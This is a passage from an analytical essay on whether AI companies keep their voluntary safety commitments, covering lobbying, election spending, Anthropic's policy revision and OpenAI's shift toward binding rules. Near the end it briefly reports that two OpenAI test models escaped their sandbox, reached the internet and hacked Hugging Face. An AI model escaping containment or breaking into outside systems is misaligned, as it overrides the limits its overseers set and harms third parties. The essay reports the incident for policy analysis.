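- It could let international inspectors visit data centres on its territory, which requires consent and a few officials but no testing laboratory.

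The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet many of its original limits, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them comply. A small state that really lacks the capacity to enforce AI rules should welcome a similar offer. If it refuses even when others would pay for the inspectors, it has some other reason, which might be concern for its sovereignty or the hope of attracting data centres with light rules.

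## Whether voluntary promises are kept

Someone who opposes binding rules because they think flexible ones work better should at least follow the flexible ones. A company that resists a testing law, promises to test voluntarily and then doesn't has undermined its own argument. Checking whether companies keep their voluntary promises is therefore a natural way to tell a sincere preference for flexible rules from safety-washing, and researchers have studied this in other industries for decades.

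The value of a kept promise as evidence of sincerity depends on how much the company must give up to keep it. Making or keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice doesn't help distinguish sincere companies from strategic ones. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and that 80% of sincere companies but only 40% of strategic ones would keep a promise that requires a large sacrifice. The chance that the company is sincere rises to 67% if it keeps the promise and falls to 25% if it doesn't.

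A company can also keep a promise without changing its behaviour, if it was already doing what it promised. This is easier to detect in older industries, where researchers can compare companies that signed a pledge with similar companies that did not.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. One code required them to keep reducing waste, which a company could do by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member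 for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. They used the toxic chemical releases that American factories must report to the government, weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the norm for its size and line of business.

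Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for differences between firms that stay constant over time. But this method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a modest effect in either direction. Members were also dirtier than the norm for their line of business when the programme began.

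Many members could still truthfully report the continuing reductions they had promised, since the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the non-members began cutting emissions faster, while the members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards the companies that had not joined. If so, membership protected companies from the pressure that was making others improve.

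Companies choose whether to join, so it is difficult to compare members with non-members. A firm might join because it finds pollution hard to cut and wants advice, or because it was about to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem in a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that affect whether a firm joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but it wouldn't directly make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner. If the programme worked, the Louisiana plant should still improve once Dow joined.

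On average, members' plants did no better than equivalent plants owned by non-members. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at members' plants rose by 7–9% relative to non-members' plants, about as much as the industry usually cuts in a year.

The raw figures suggest the opposite. Between 1990 and 2000, this measure of pollution fell by 11.8% a year among participants and only 2.6% a year among non-participants. The trade association could have published these accurate figures as proof of success. The advantage disappeared only when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared participants with similar non-participants. AI companies' own reports of progress since signing a pledge deserve the same caution.

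Both studies measure only pollution. Responsible Care also had codes on transport, worker safety and emergencies, and it may have done more good there. The programme also did not require outside certification before 2002, so the results may not apply to its later form.

A similar programme in the American nuclear industry seems to have worked much better. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It involved fewer companies, which competed less, and it had a powerful regulator behind it. The industry body twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and CAISI can't shut anything down.

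### Early and late joiners of a climate programme

In the early 1990s, American electricity companies faced possible limits on their carbon dioxide emissions. Their trade associations and the Department of Energy created the Climate Challenge, in which each company chose its own target for 2000 and could leave at any time without penalty. The department openly wrote that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

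Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities that generated 61% of the country's electricity. Sixty-two joined the voluntary agreement at its official launch in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. From 1996 to 2000, participants as a whole emitted no less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than non-participants, after allowing for other differences. Early joiners did significantly better than non-participants, but late joiners did not.

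The size of the early joiners' advantage is uncertain. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at a 14.1% reduction, but in their worked example emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a cut of about 70%. They also modeled the level of emissions, not the change since a company joined, so some early joiners may have been cleaner before they joined.

Early joiners had several reasons besides sincerity to cut emissions. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more dealing with regulators. They were more often among the largest sellers in their states, and they had already invested more in pollution controls. The Department of Energy had also hinted that early reductions might earn credit under a future law.

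The late joiners had invested even less in pollution controls than the non-participants. By the time they signed, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the launch, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A dirty company could avoid that criticism by signing, whether or not it changed anything else.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) examined when voluntary promises lead to action in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, comparing those that had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying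 the law were less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helps and threats don't, plausibly because a company that signs to escape a particular penalty gets what it wants on the day it signs, while a company that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to comply. AI developers have often signed pledges while governments were considering laws, and few inspectors have visited them afterwards, which makes the developers less likely to keep their pledges.

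### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed check on an AI pledge. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and all four settled the rest together.

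| When the company signed | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% | 36.7–83.3% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% | 36.7–53.3% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% | – |

The overall average was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest.

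Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't fit the scores it lists.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The next weakest area reported was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%, with eight companies at zero. Secrecy can't easily explain these low scores, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

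The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking and tracing AI-generated sound and images. But half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, so they got the points automatically. The other half still averaged 83.9%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. On the whole, companies did well on promises that were easy to keep or commercially useful. A strategic signatory would do the same, but a sincere company might also start with the easy promises.

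The 24-point gap between the July and September signatories resembles the one between the early and late utilities. The extra two months probably don't explain it, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The kind of company matters more. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and none of the September signatories did. The exception in July, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average, but this is weak evidence on its own because most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft in March 2024.

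The commitments also suited the July group better. The July text used several of those companies' own models as the standard for what counted as powerful, while the September group included companies such as Palantir, whose main business is not building frontier models. The utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early had likewise helped write its rules. They were also a different kind of company, so the two explanations overlap. Companies that sign early seem to be visible, under pressure and already doing some of what they promise. An observer should expect less of a late signatory, but signing early doesn't prove that a company is sincere.

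Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the commitments, so their results can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The chemical and electricity studies could at least address that question.

### What public evidence measures

The 53% average reflects only what companies documented publicly, so they may have kept some of the promises in the other 47%. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that meets 27 of the 30 indicators but documents only 18 of them would score 60%, the same as a company that meets 18 and documents them all.

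Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Details of how a developer protects its model weights would help a thief, and some information belongs partly to a government or another company. Still, at least one company published enough to meet each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some of the commitments were so vague that nobody could say what would count as breaking them.

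Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did about each commitment. A company that sincerely prefers voluntary rules has a reason to do this without being asked, because it needs evidence that voluntary rules work. It could mark the parts it has to keep secret and let a trusted outsider check them. A company that says nothing might still be keeping its promises, but it gives legislators no reason to rely on them.

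### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy AI systems if they couldn't sufficiently mitigate the risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised to publish frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

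Outsiders can check the second promise easily, because a company either has a published framework or doesn't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twenty companies that had made the promise and twelve that had published a policy. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' promises, was already close to accusing companies of safety-washing in February 2025, when the frameworks were due. In a press release that appears in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it urged governments to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they failed to keep.

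The leading American developers all have frameworks now, but it is harder to tell whether they follow them. The evidence from 2026 consists of individual cases rather than a full scorecard like the one for the White House commitments. Gallagher describes several of these cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months late. The fuller version had an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater risk when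 it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

Other companies' rules were less clear, which made disputes over them harder to settle. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics thought this classification required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording of its rules was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

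Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In the same month it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and that additional tests had shown it was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update had already been running on the new model.

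Each company interpreted its own rule, and each interpretation allowed the release. Any one of these interpretations could be honest. A company would be more convincing if it published its interpretation before it knew which model would be affected, or if it let an outside body settle disputes about the rule. Judging companies by their breaches can also penalize precise promises. xAI's rule was precise enough for anyone to see the problem, and a vaguer one would have spared it the criticism. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases are poor evidence of how often companies comply.

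### When rivals make a promise too expensive

A sincere company can also break a promise because its competitors didn't make or keep the same one. Suppose a company values the safety benefit of a six-month delay at 5. If its rivals delay too, it loses 2 in sales, so the delay is worthwhile. If it delays alone, it loses 10, so it would break its promise even though it cares just as much about safety.

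Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, argued in 2024 that the way frontier AI is funded makes this likely. Investors and suppliers of computing power pay for training runs that cost billions of dollars, and they won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that begins with safety as its main aim has to satisfy them to stay at the frontier.

Competition can therefore excuse a broken promise. But if rivals make a voluntary promise impossible to keep, voluntary promises are not enough for that duty, and a company that uses this excuse contradicts itself if it still argues that they are. The company in the example should want a binding rule, since it would gain 5 and lose only 2 if everyone had to delay. It might reject a particular bill as badly written, but then it should be able to describe one it would accept.

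### Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made one of the most demanding voluntary promises in the industry and later withdrew it. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Such policies later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

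Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. In Anthropic (2026), the company's announcement, it wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic and its leaders also gave more specific reasons:

- **Competition.** Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".
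- **A lack of regulation.** Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" together with the absence of effective rules for the industry.
- **Distorted judgment.** Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions as a result.

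Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the policy change as a broken promise, and that some now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, the original policy had also promised regular updates, so changing it was always allowed. But a promise to pause is not much of a costly signal if the company can delete it once pausing becomes expensive.

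A company can end up with the same new text whether it is honestly revising a promise or retreating from it. It helps to look at how much notice the company gave, whether its reasons hold up, when it made the change, and what it replaced the old duty with.

Anthropic gave no advance notice of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on the day the company announced it, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand. But the company made the change openly, as an honest reformer would, and listed the earlier versions so that anyone could compare them.

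The reasons vary in strength. Anthropic already faced strong competition in 2023, and a promise to pause alone matters mainly when rivals may carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. Commercial pressure was similarly foreseeable, and much of the purpose of the pause commitment was to resist it.

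The complaint about regulation is more useful because it implies that Anthropic should support rules that also bind its rivals. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to let the government block unsafe models is consistent with that complaint. Karnofsky's argument can also be tested. If fear of triggering a pause had discouraged Anthropic from finding dangers, it should now report them earlier and more plainly.

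The timing of the revision is ambiguous. A change looks most like a retreat if the old rule was about to stop a profitable model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, less than two months after the revision. Outsiders would need to know what the company's internal tests showed in February to judge whether the old policy would have required a pause. Even so, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public suggests that it was still willing to give up some revenue for safety.

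Gallagher is also concerned that, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, which it had endorsed. The framework defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could break without breaking the law.

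Companies have an honest reason to keep two documents, one legal and one voluntary, because their lawyers would probably remove the ambitious promises if every promise became a legal duty. But this justifies a thin legal document only as long as the voluntary one remains demanding, and Anthropic dropped the promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Version 3.0 replaces the old duty mostly with duties to plan and report. It contains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports with a procedure for external review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. For someone worried about unreliable tests, this is a reasonable exchange, because more people examine the evidence and no single result decides what happens. It also gives up the part of the policy that would have been most burdensome for Anthropic. A critical review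 could embarrass the company, but it would not trigger an automatic pause.

The new duties are at least easier to check than a promise about a situation that may never arise. Outsiders can see whether the reports appear on time, whether the reviewers are independent and get enough access, and whether Anthropic acts on their criticism. They will also have to track changes to the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and Anthropic updated its policy page again on 26 May. Frequent changes can mean that a company is learning quickly, but they make it harder to hold the company to any one version. Anthropic could help by listing every duty it removes next to whatever replaces it.

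## Lobbying, political spending and changes of position

A company can keep every promise in its safety policy while its lobbyists, or a trade association or political group it pays, oppose laws that would make those promises compulsory. This kind of conduct is the basis for two tests of whether a company sincerely prefers flexible rules or is safety-washing.

- **Consistency.** Does the actor give the same reasons in public, in private lobbying and through the groups it funds?
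- **Response.** Does its position change when the obstacle it named goes away, or only when its reputation is at risk?

A company fails the consistency test when its reasons conflict, not when it emphasizes different reasons to different audiences. It can sensibly talk about measurement to a testing agency and about jobs to a senator. But suppose it tells the public that it opposes a bill because the required tests are immature, then privately asks a senator to delete the bill's whistleblower protections. Its public reason doesn't explain that request, because whistleblower protections need no test.

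### What companies do in private

Most lobbying leaves no public record of what anyone said, so researchers have to ask people who saw it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other policy experts, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei conducted the interviews in January and February 2024, showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI.

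| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which risks and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or equipping researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
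| Media capture | Influencing officials through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |

The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up as important, not how much influence it had. Donations would probably rank higher today, since the interviews took place 18 months before the industry's first big election fund.

Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that serves private interests at the public's expense. Most of the experts did not think this had already happened to American AI policy. They mainly worried that companies would get weak rules or none. One former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where officials can't match their knowledge. The sincere arguments about immature tests and ageing definitions are also technical,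 so a strategic company has good reason to use them.

There is little evidence on the consistency test itself. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but they base this on two press reports, not on their interviews. In one of those reports, published in *Time*, Billy Perrigo found that in 2022 OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. A year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. Altman mainly wanted rules for future models more powerful than GPT-3, so the two positions are compatible, though the lobbying would have surprised someone who had heard only the speeches.

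Trade associations make the test harder to apply. One congressional staffer told Wei that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts said that large companies have more control over an association's decisions. A company can therefore praise a bill while its association fights it. The company may have been outvoted or not consulted. But it could easily disagree in public, so its silence is some reason to doubt its praise.

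American lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and on which bills, but don't have to show which side it took. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million and OpenAI $1.02 million. Anthropic was asking for more regulation than OpenAI at the time, so a large lobbying budget doesn't by itself mean a company is resisting rules.

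### Who paid for the 2026 election campaigns

Election spending leaves a better record because super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, must report their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two networks.

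| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | About $15 million in support |

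Four people gave almost all the money in Leading the Future's filings. Two are Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The other two are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of those filings, gives a combined total of $80.8 million. But $5 million of that seems to be a transfer that NOTUS reported in January between two of the network's own committees, so the outside money comes to about $76 million.

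In April the network itself claimed much more, saying that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be in its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, and some may be pledged money that never arrived, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million.

Leading the Future's committees spent $37.3 million directly on 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and 22% opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. He lost a congressional primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Molly White, who runs the tracker, told NPR that a main purpose of such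 spending is to warn other candidates.

If so, the warning had mixed results. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance observers thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in November, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also lost.

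### Brockman's money and OpenAI's policy

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* does not list OpenAI itself among the top donors to Leading the Future. Citation Needed lists $25 million under an "AI company", apparently because it groups the Brockmans' gifts under Greg Brockman's employer. Transformer warns against this, because an employee's gift may not reflect what the company wants.

A company president's gift deserves more attention than an ordinary employee's, because the president helps set policy. Some OpenAI staff saw Brockman's gift as an attempt by the leadership to block regulation, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Brockman had said he gave the money in a personal capacity. He had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million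 Trump War Chest* (2026).

In June 2026, OpenAI said in a post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had given employees a preview on 1 June. Ten days after the post appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that he had no plans to give more to the political group he had funded and felt terrible that it had become "so much of a distraction". In July, some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

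The RAISE Act offers better evidence than a disclaimer, which is easy to write, that OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, were acting separately. OpenAI says it supported the law, while Leading the Future, which Brockman helped fund, attacked it in advertisements and spent millions against its co-author. But Brockman said he stopped funding the group because of the effect on his colleagues, and he didn't say that he had changed his mind about regulation. His withdrawal therefore counts as a reaction to reputation on the response test, though it concerns only his own money.

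### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic's gifts are company policy. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February 2026 and asked for transparency rules, export controls on chips and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough. It repeated its June call for the government to have the power to slow or block dangerous releases, and cited the thousands of serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

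Both gifts went to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to the Public First super PACs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) gave the impression that the first gift was election money. In July, Anthropic wrote that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money, according to Sledge.

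The restriction may have had little practical effect. Suppose a nonprofit was going to spend $10 million of its other donors' money on public education. If Anthropic pays for the education, the nonprofit can spend that $10 million on something else, including elections. Public First Action had plenty of other money to redirect, having raised more than $80 million from all sources by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Nonprofits may also run advertisements that criticise a candidate by name, as long as they avoid phrases like "vote against".

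Anthropic does well on the part of the consistency test that outsiders can check, because the group it funds asks for much the same things as the company. Outsiders don't know whether its lobbyists do too. Its position has also become stricter. In 2024 it wrote that the benefits of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, probably outweighed the costs, but it did not endorse the bill.

Consistency is limited evidence of sincerity, because a company can ask for the same self-serving rule everywhere. Export controls on chips, for example, hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. White told NPR that the fight between the two networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic denies that its proposals are for its own benefit and points out that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

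### One national law, or no state laws?

Leading the Future's most frequent argument is that fifty different state laws would be worse than one national law. This is reasonable, since states can define the same incident differently, set different deadlines, and ask for the same information on different forms. Preempting these laws with a national one would end the duplication, but it would also end the duties the state laws impose if the national law didn't replace them.

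An invented example shows the difference between safety-washing and a sincere preference for flexible rules. Five states each require developers to test their models and publish the results. A company spends $10 million on testing and can use the same tests in all five states, but each state's paperwork costs another $1 million.

| Situation | Testing | Paperwork | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five state laws | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
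| One equally strict national law | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| Preemption with no national duties | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patchwork of state laws accounts for only $4 million of the company's $15 million in costs. A company that objects to the patchwork should be satisfied with the national law, which removes that cost and keeps the testing, but one that objects to the testing gains much more from preemption alone than from that law. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether an actor would accept preemption only as part of a national law at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.

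Leading the Future does poorly on this question. Its mission statement lists things to oppose, including policies that "stifle innovation". The group argues for national standards and safeguards, but NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws. Congress twice rejected attempts to limit state AI laws in 2025.

The network's campaign against Bores is also hard to explain by a dislike of state laws. In one advertisement, it complained that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork". But Bores was running for Congress, where he could no longer have written state laws and could have helped write the single national law the network says it wants. The network may have expected him to vote against preemption. It may also have expected him to write a strict national law, but that would be a reason to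 oppose him only if the network objected to strict rules as well as duplicate ones.

In its February announcement, Anthropic opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". This is close to the condition a sincere actor would set, but it leaves open who decides whether the safeguards are stronger.

OpenAI's position has moved towards that condition. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This would have replaced binding duties with nonbinding ones. By September 2026 it wanted a compulsory national law and thought states should keep legislating until Congress passed one. It called this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards that Congress can later turn into national law.

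OpenAI is still selective about which state laws it supports. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company had not commented on a Florida proposal that would allow criminal sanctions and let the state suspend an AI company. A sincere supporter of state laws may dislike a particular one, and the power to suspend a company is unusually strong.

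### How OpenAI came to ask for binding rules

OpenAI's change over little more than a year gives the response test its fullest case.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Asked California to avoid new state duties while legislators considered SB 53 | Congress had recently rejected a ban on state AI laws |
| June 2026 | Published a blueprint for a federal law with compulsory testing | Staff were criticising Brockman's donation |
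| July 2026 | Disclosed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face | Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later |
| 21 August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 | The July hack had triggered no disclosure rule |
| 9 September 2026 | Called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills | It had released GPT-6 Astra about a week earlier |
| 15 September 2026 | Backed compulsory audits in the federal FRONTIER Act | Congress was unlikely to act before the elections |
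| 1 November 2026 | Announced plans for mandatory "speed limits" on AI | The elections were two days away |

In 2025, OpenAI's main complaint about SB 53 was duplication. In a letter to Newsom, it proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 became law without that provision.

In the July incident, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it without being legally required to.

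A month later, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack but not a model that broke into its own developer's systems. OpenAI did, however, also ask for stronger security against models that get around internal controls.

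OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made the most general statement of the new position in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and incident reporting. The national rules would also have to change with the technology, so OpenAI was now asking for something close to an adjustable binding rule.

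Lehane also said that OpenAI was endorsing California bills it had not endorsed before because it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". As evidence, Lehane cited Astra and research in which AI agents completed tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that the company had delayed Astra's release over cybersecurity concerns.

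OpenAI has mostly kept to this position since then. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described the company as "most supportive" of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman said OpenAI would slow its own development where necessary without waiting for Congress. The company also signed the White House accord later in September and the Paris Call in November, both nonbinding.

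### Three explanations for the change

In the R, E, L model, a company can start accepting a binding rule it used to refuse because its reputational gain (R) has risen or its cost (E if the company is sincere, L if it is strategic) has fallen.

**New evidence lowers E.** As models become more dangerous, even a badly fitting rule can prevent more harm, so one that wasn't worth having in 2025 might be worth having in 2026. OpenAI gives this explanation itself, and the June blueprint supports it because it shows the company was already asking for compulsory testing before the Hugging Face hack.

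The explanation doesn't fully answer OpenAI's old objection. OpenAI had complained about overlapping rules, and that problem had grown by September 2026, because more states had passed their own laws and there was still no national one. OpenAI could reply that the states' laws were becoming more alike, or that the danger now outweighed the inconvenience of overlapping rules. But it had been predicting rapid progress for years, and a law takes time to prepare. If it expected much more capable models by 2026, it had a reason to want SB 53 in 2025.

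**A damaged reputation raises R.** After the hack, OpenAI had more to gain from being seen to support strict rules. Some of its support also took little effort or risk. It endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had passed them, so it gave up any chance to weaken them but did none of the work of getting them passed. By 16 September, Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Supporting a federal mandate is less risky when it probably won't pass soon.

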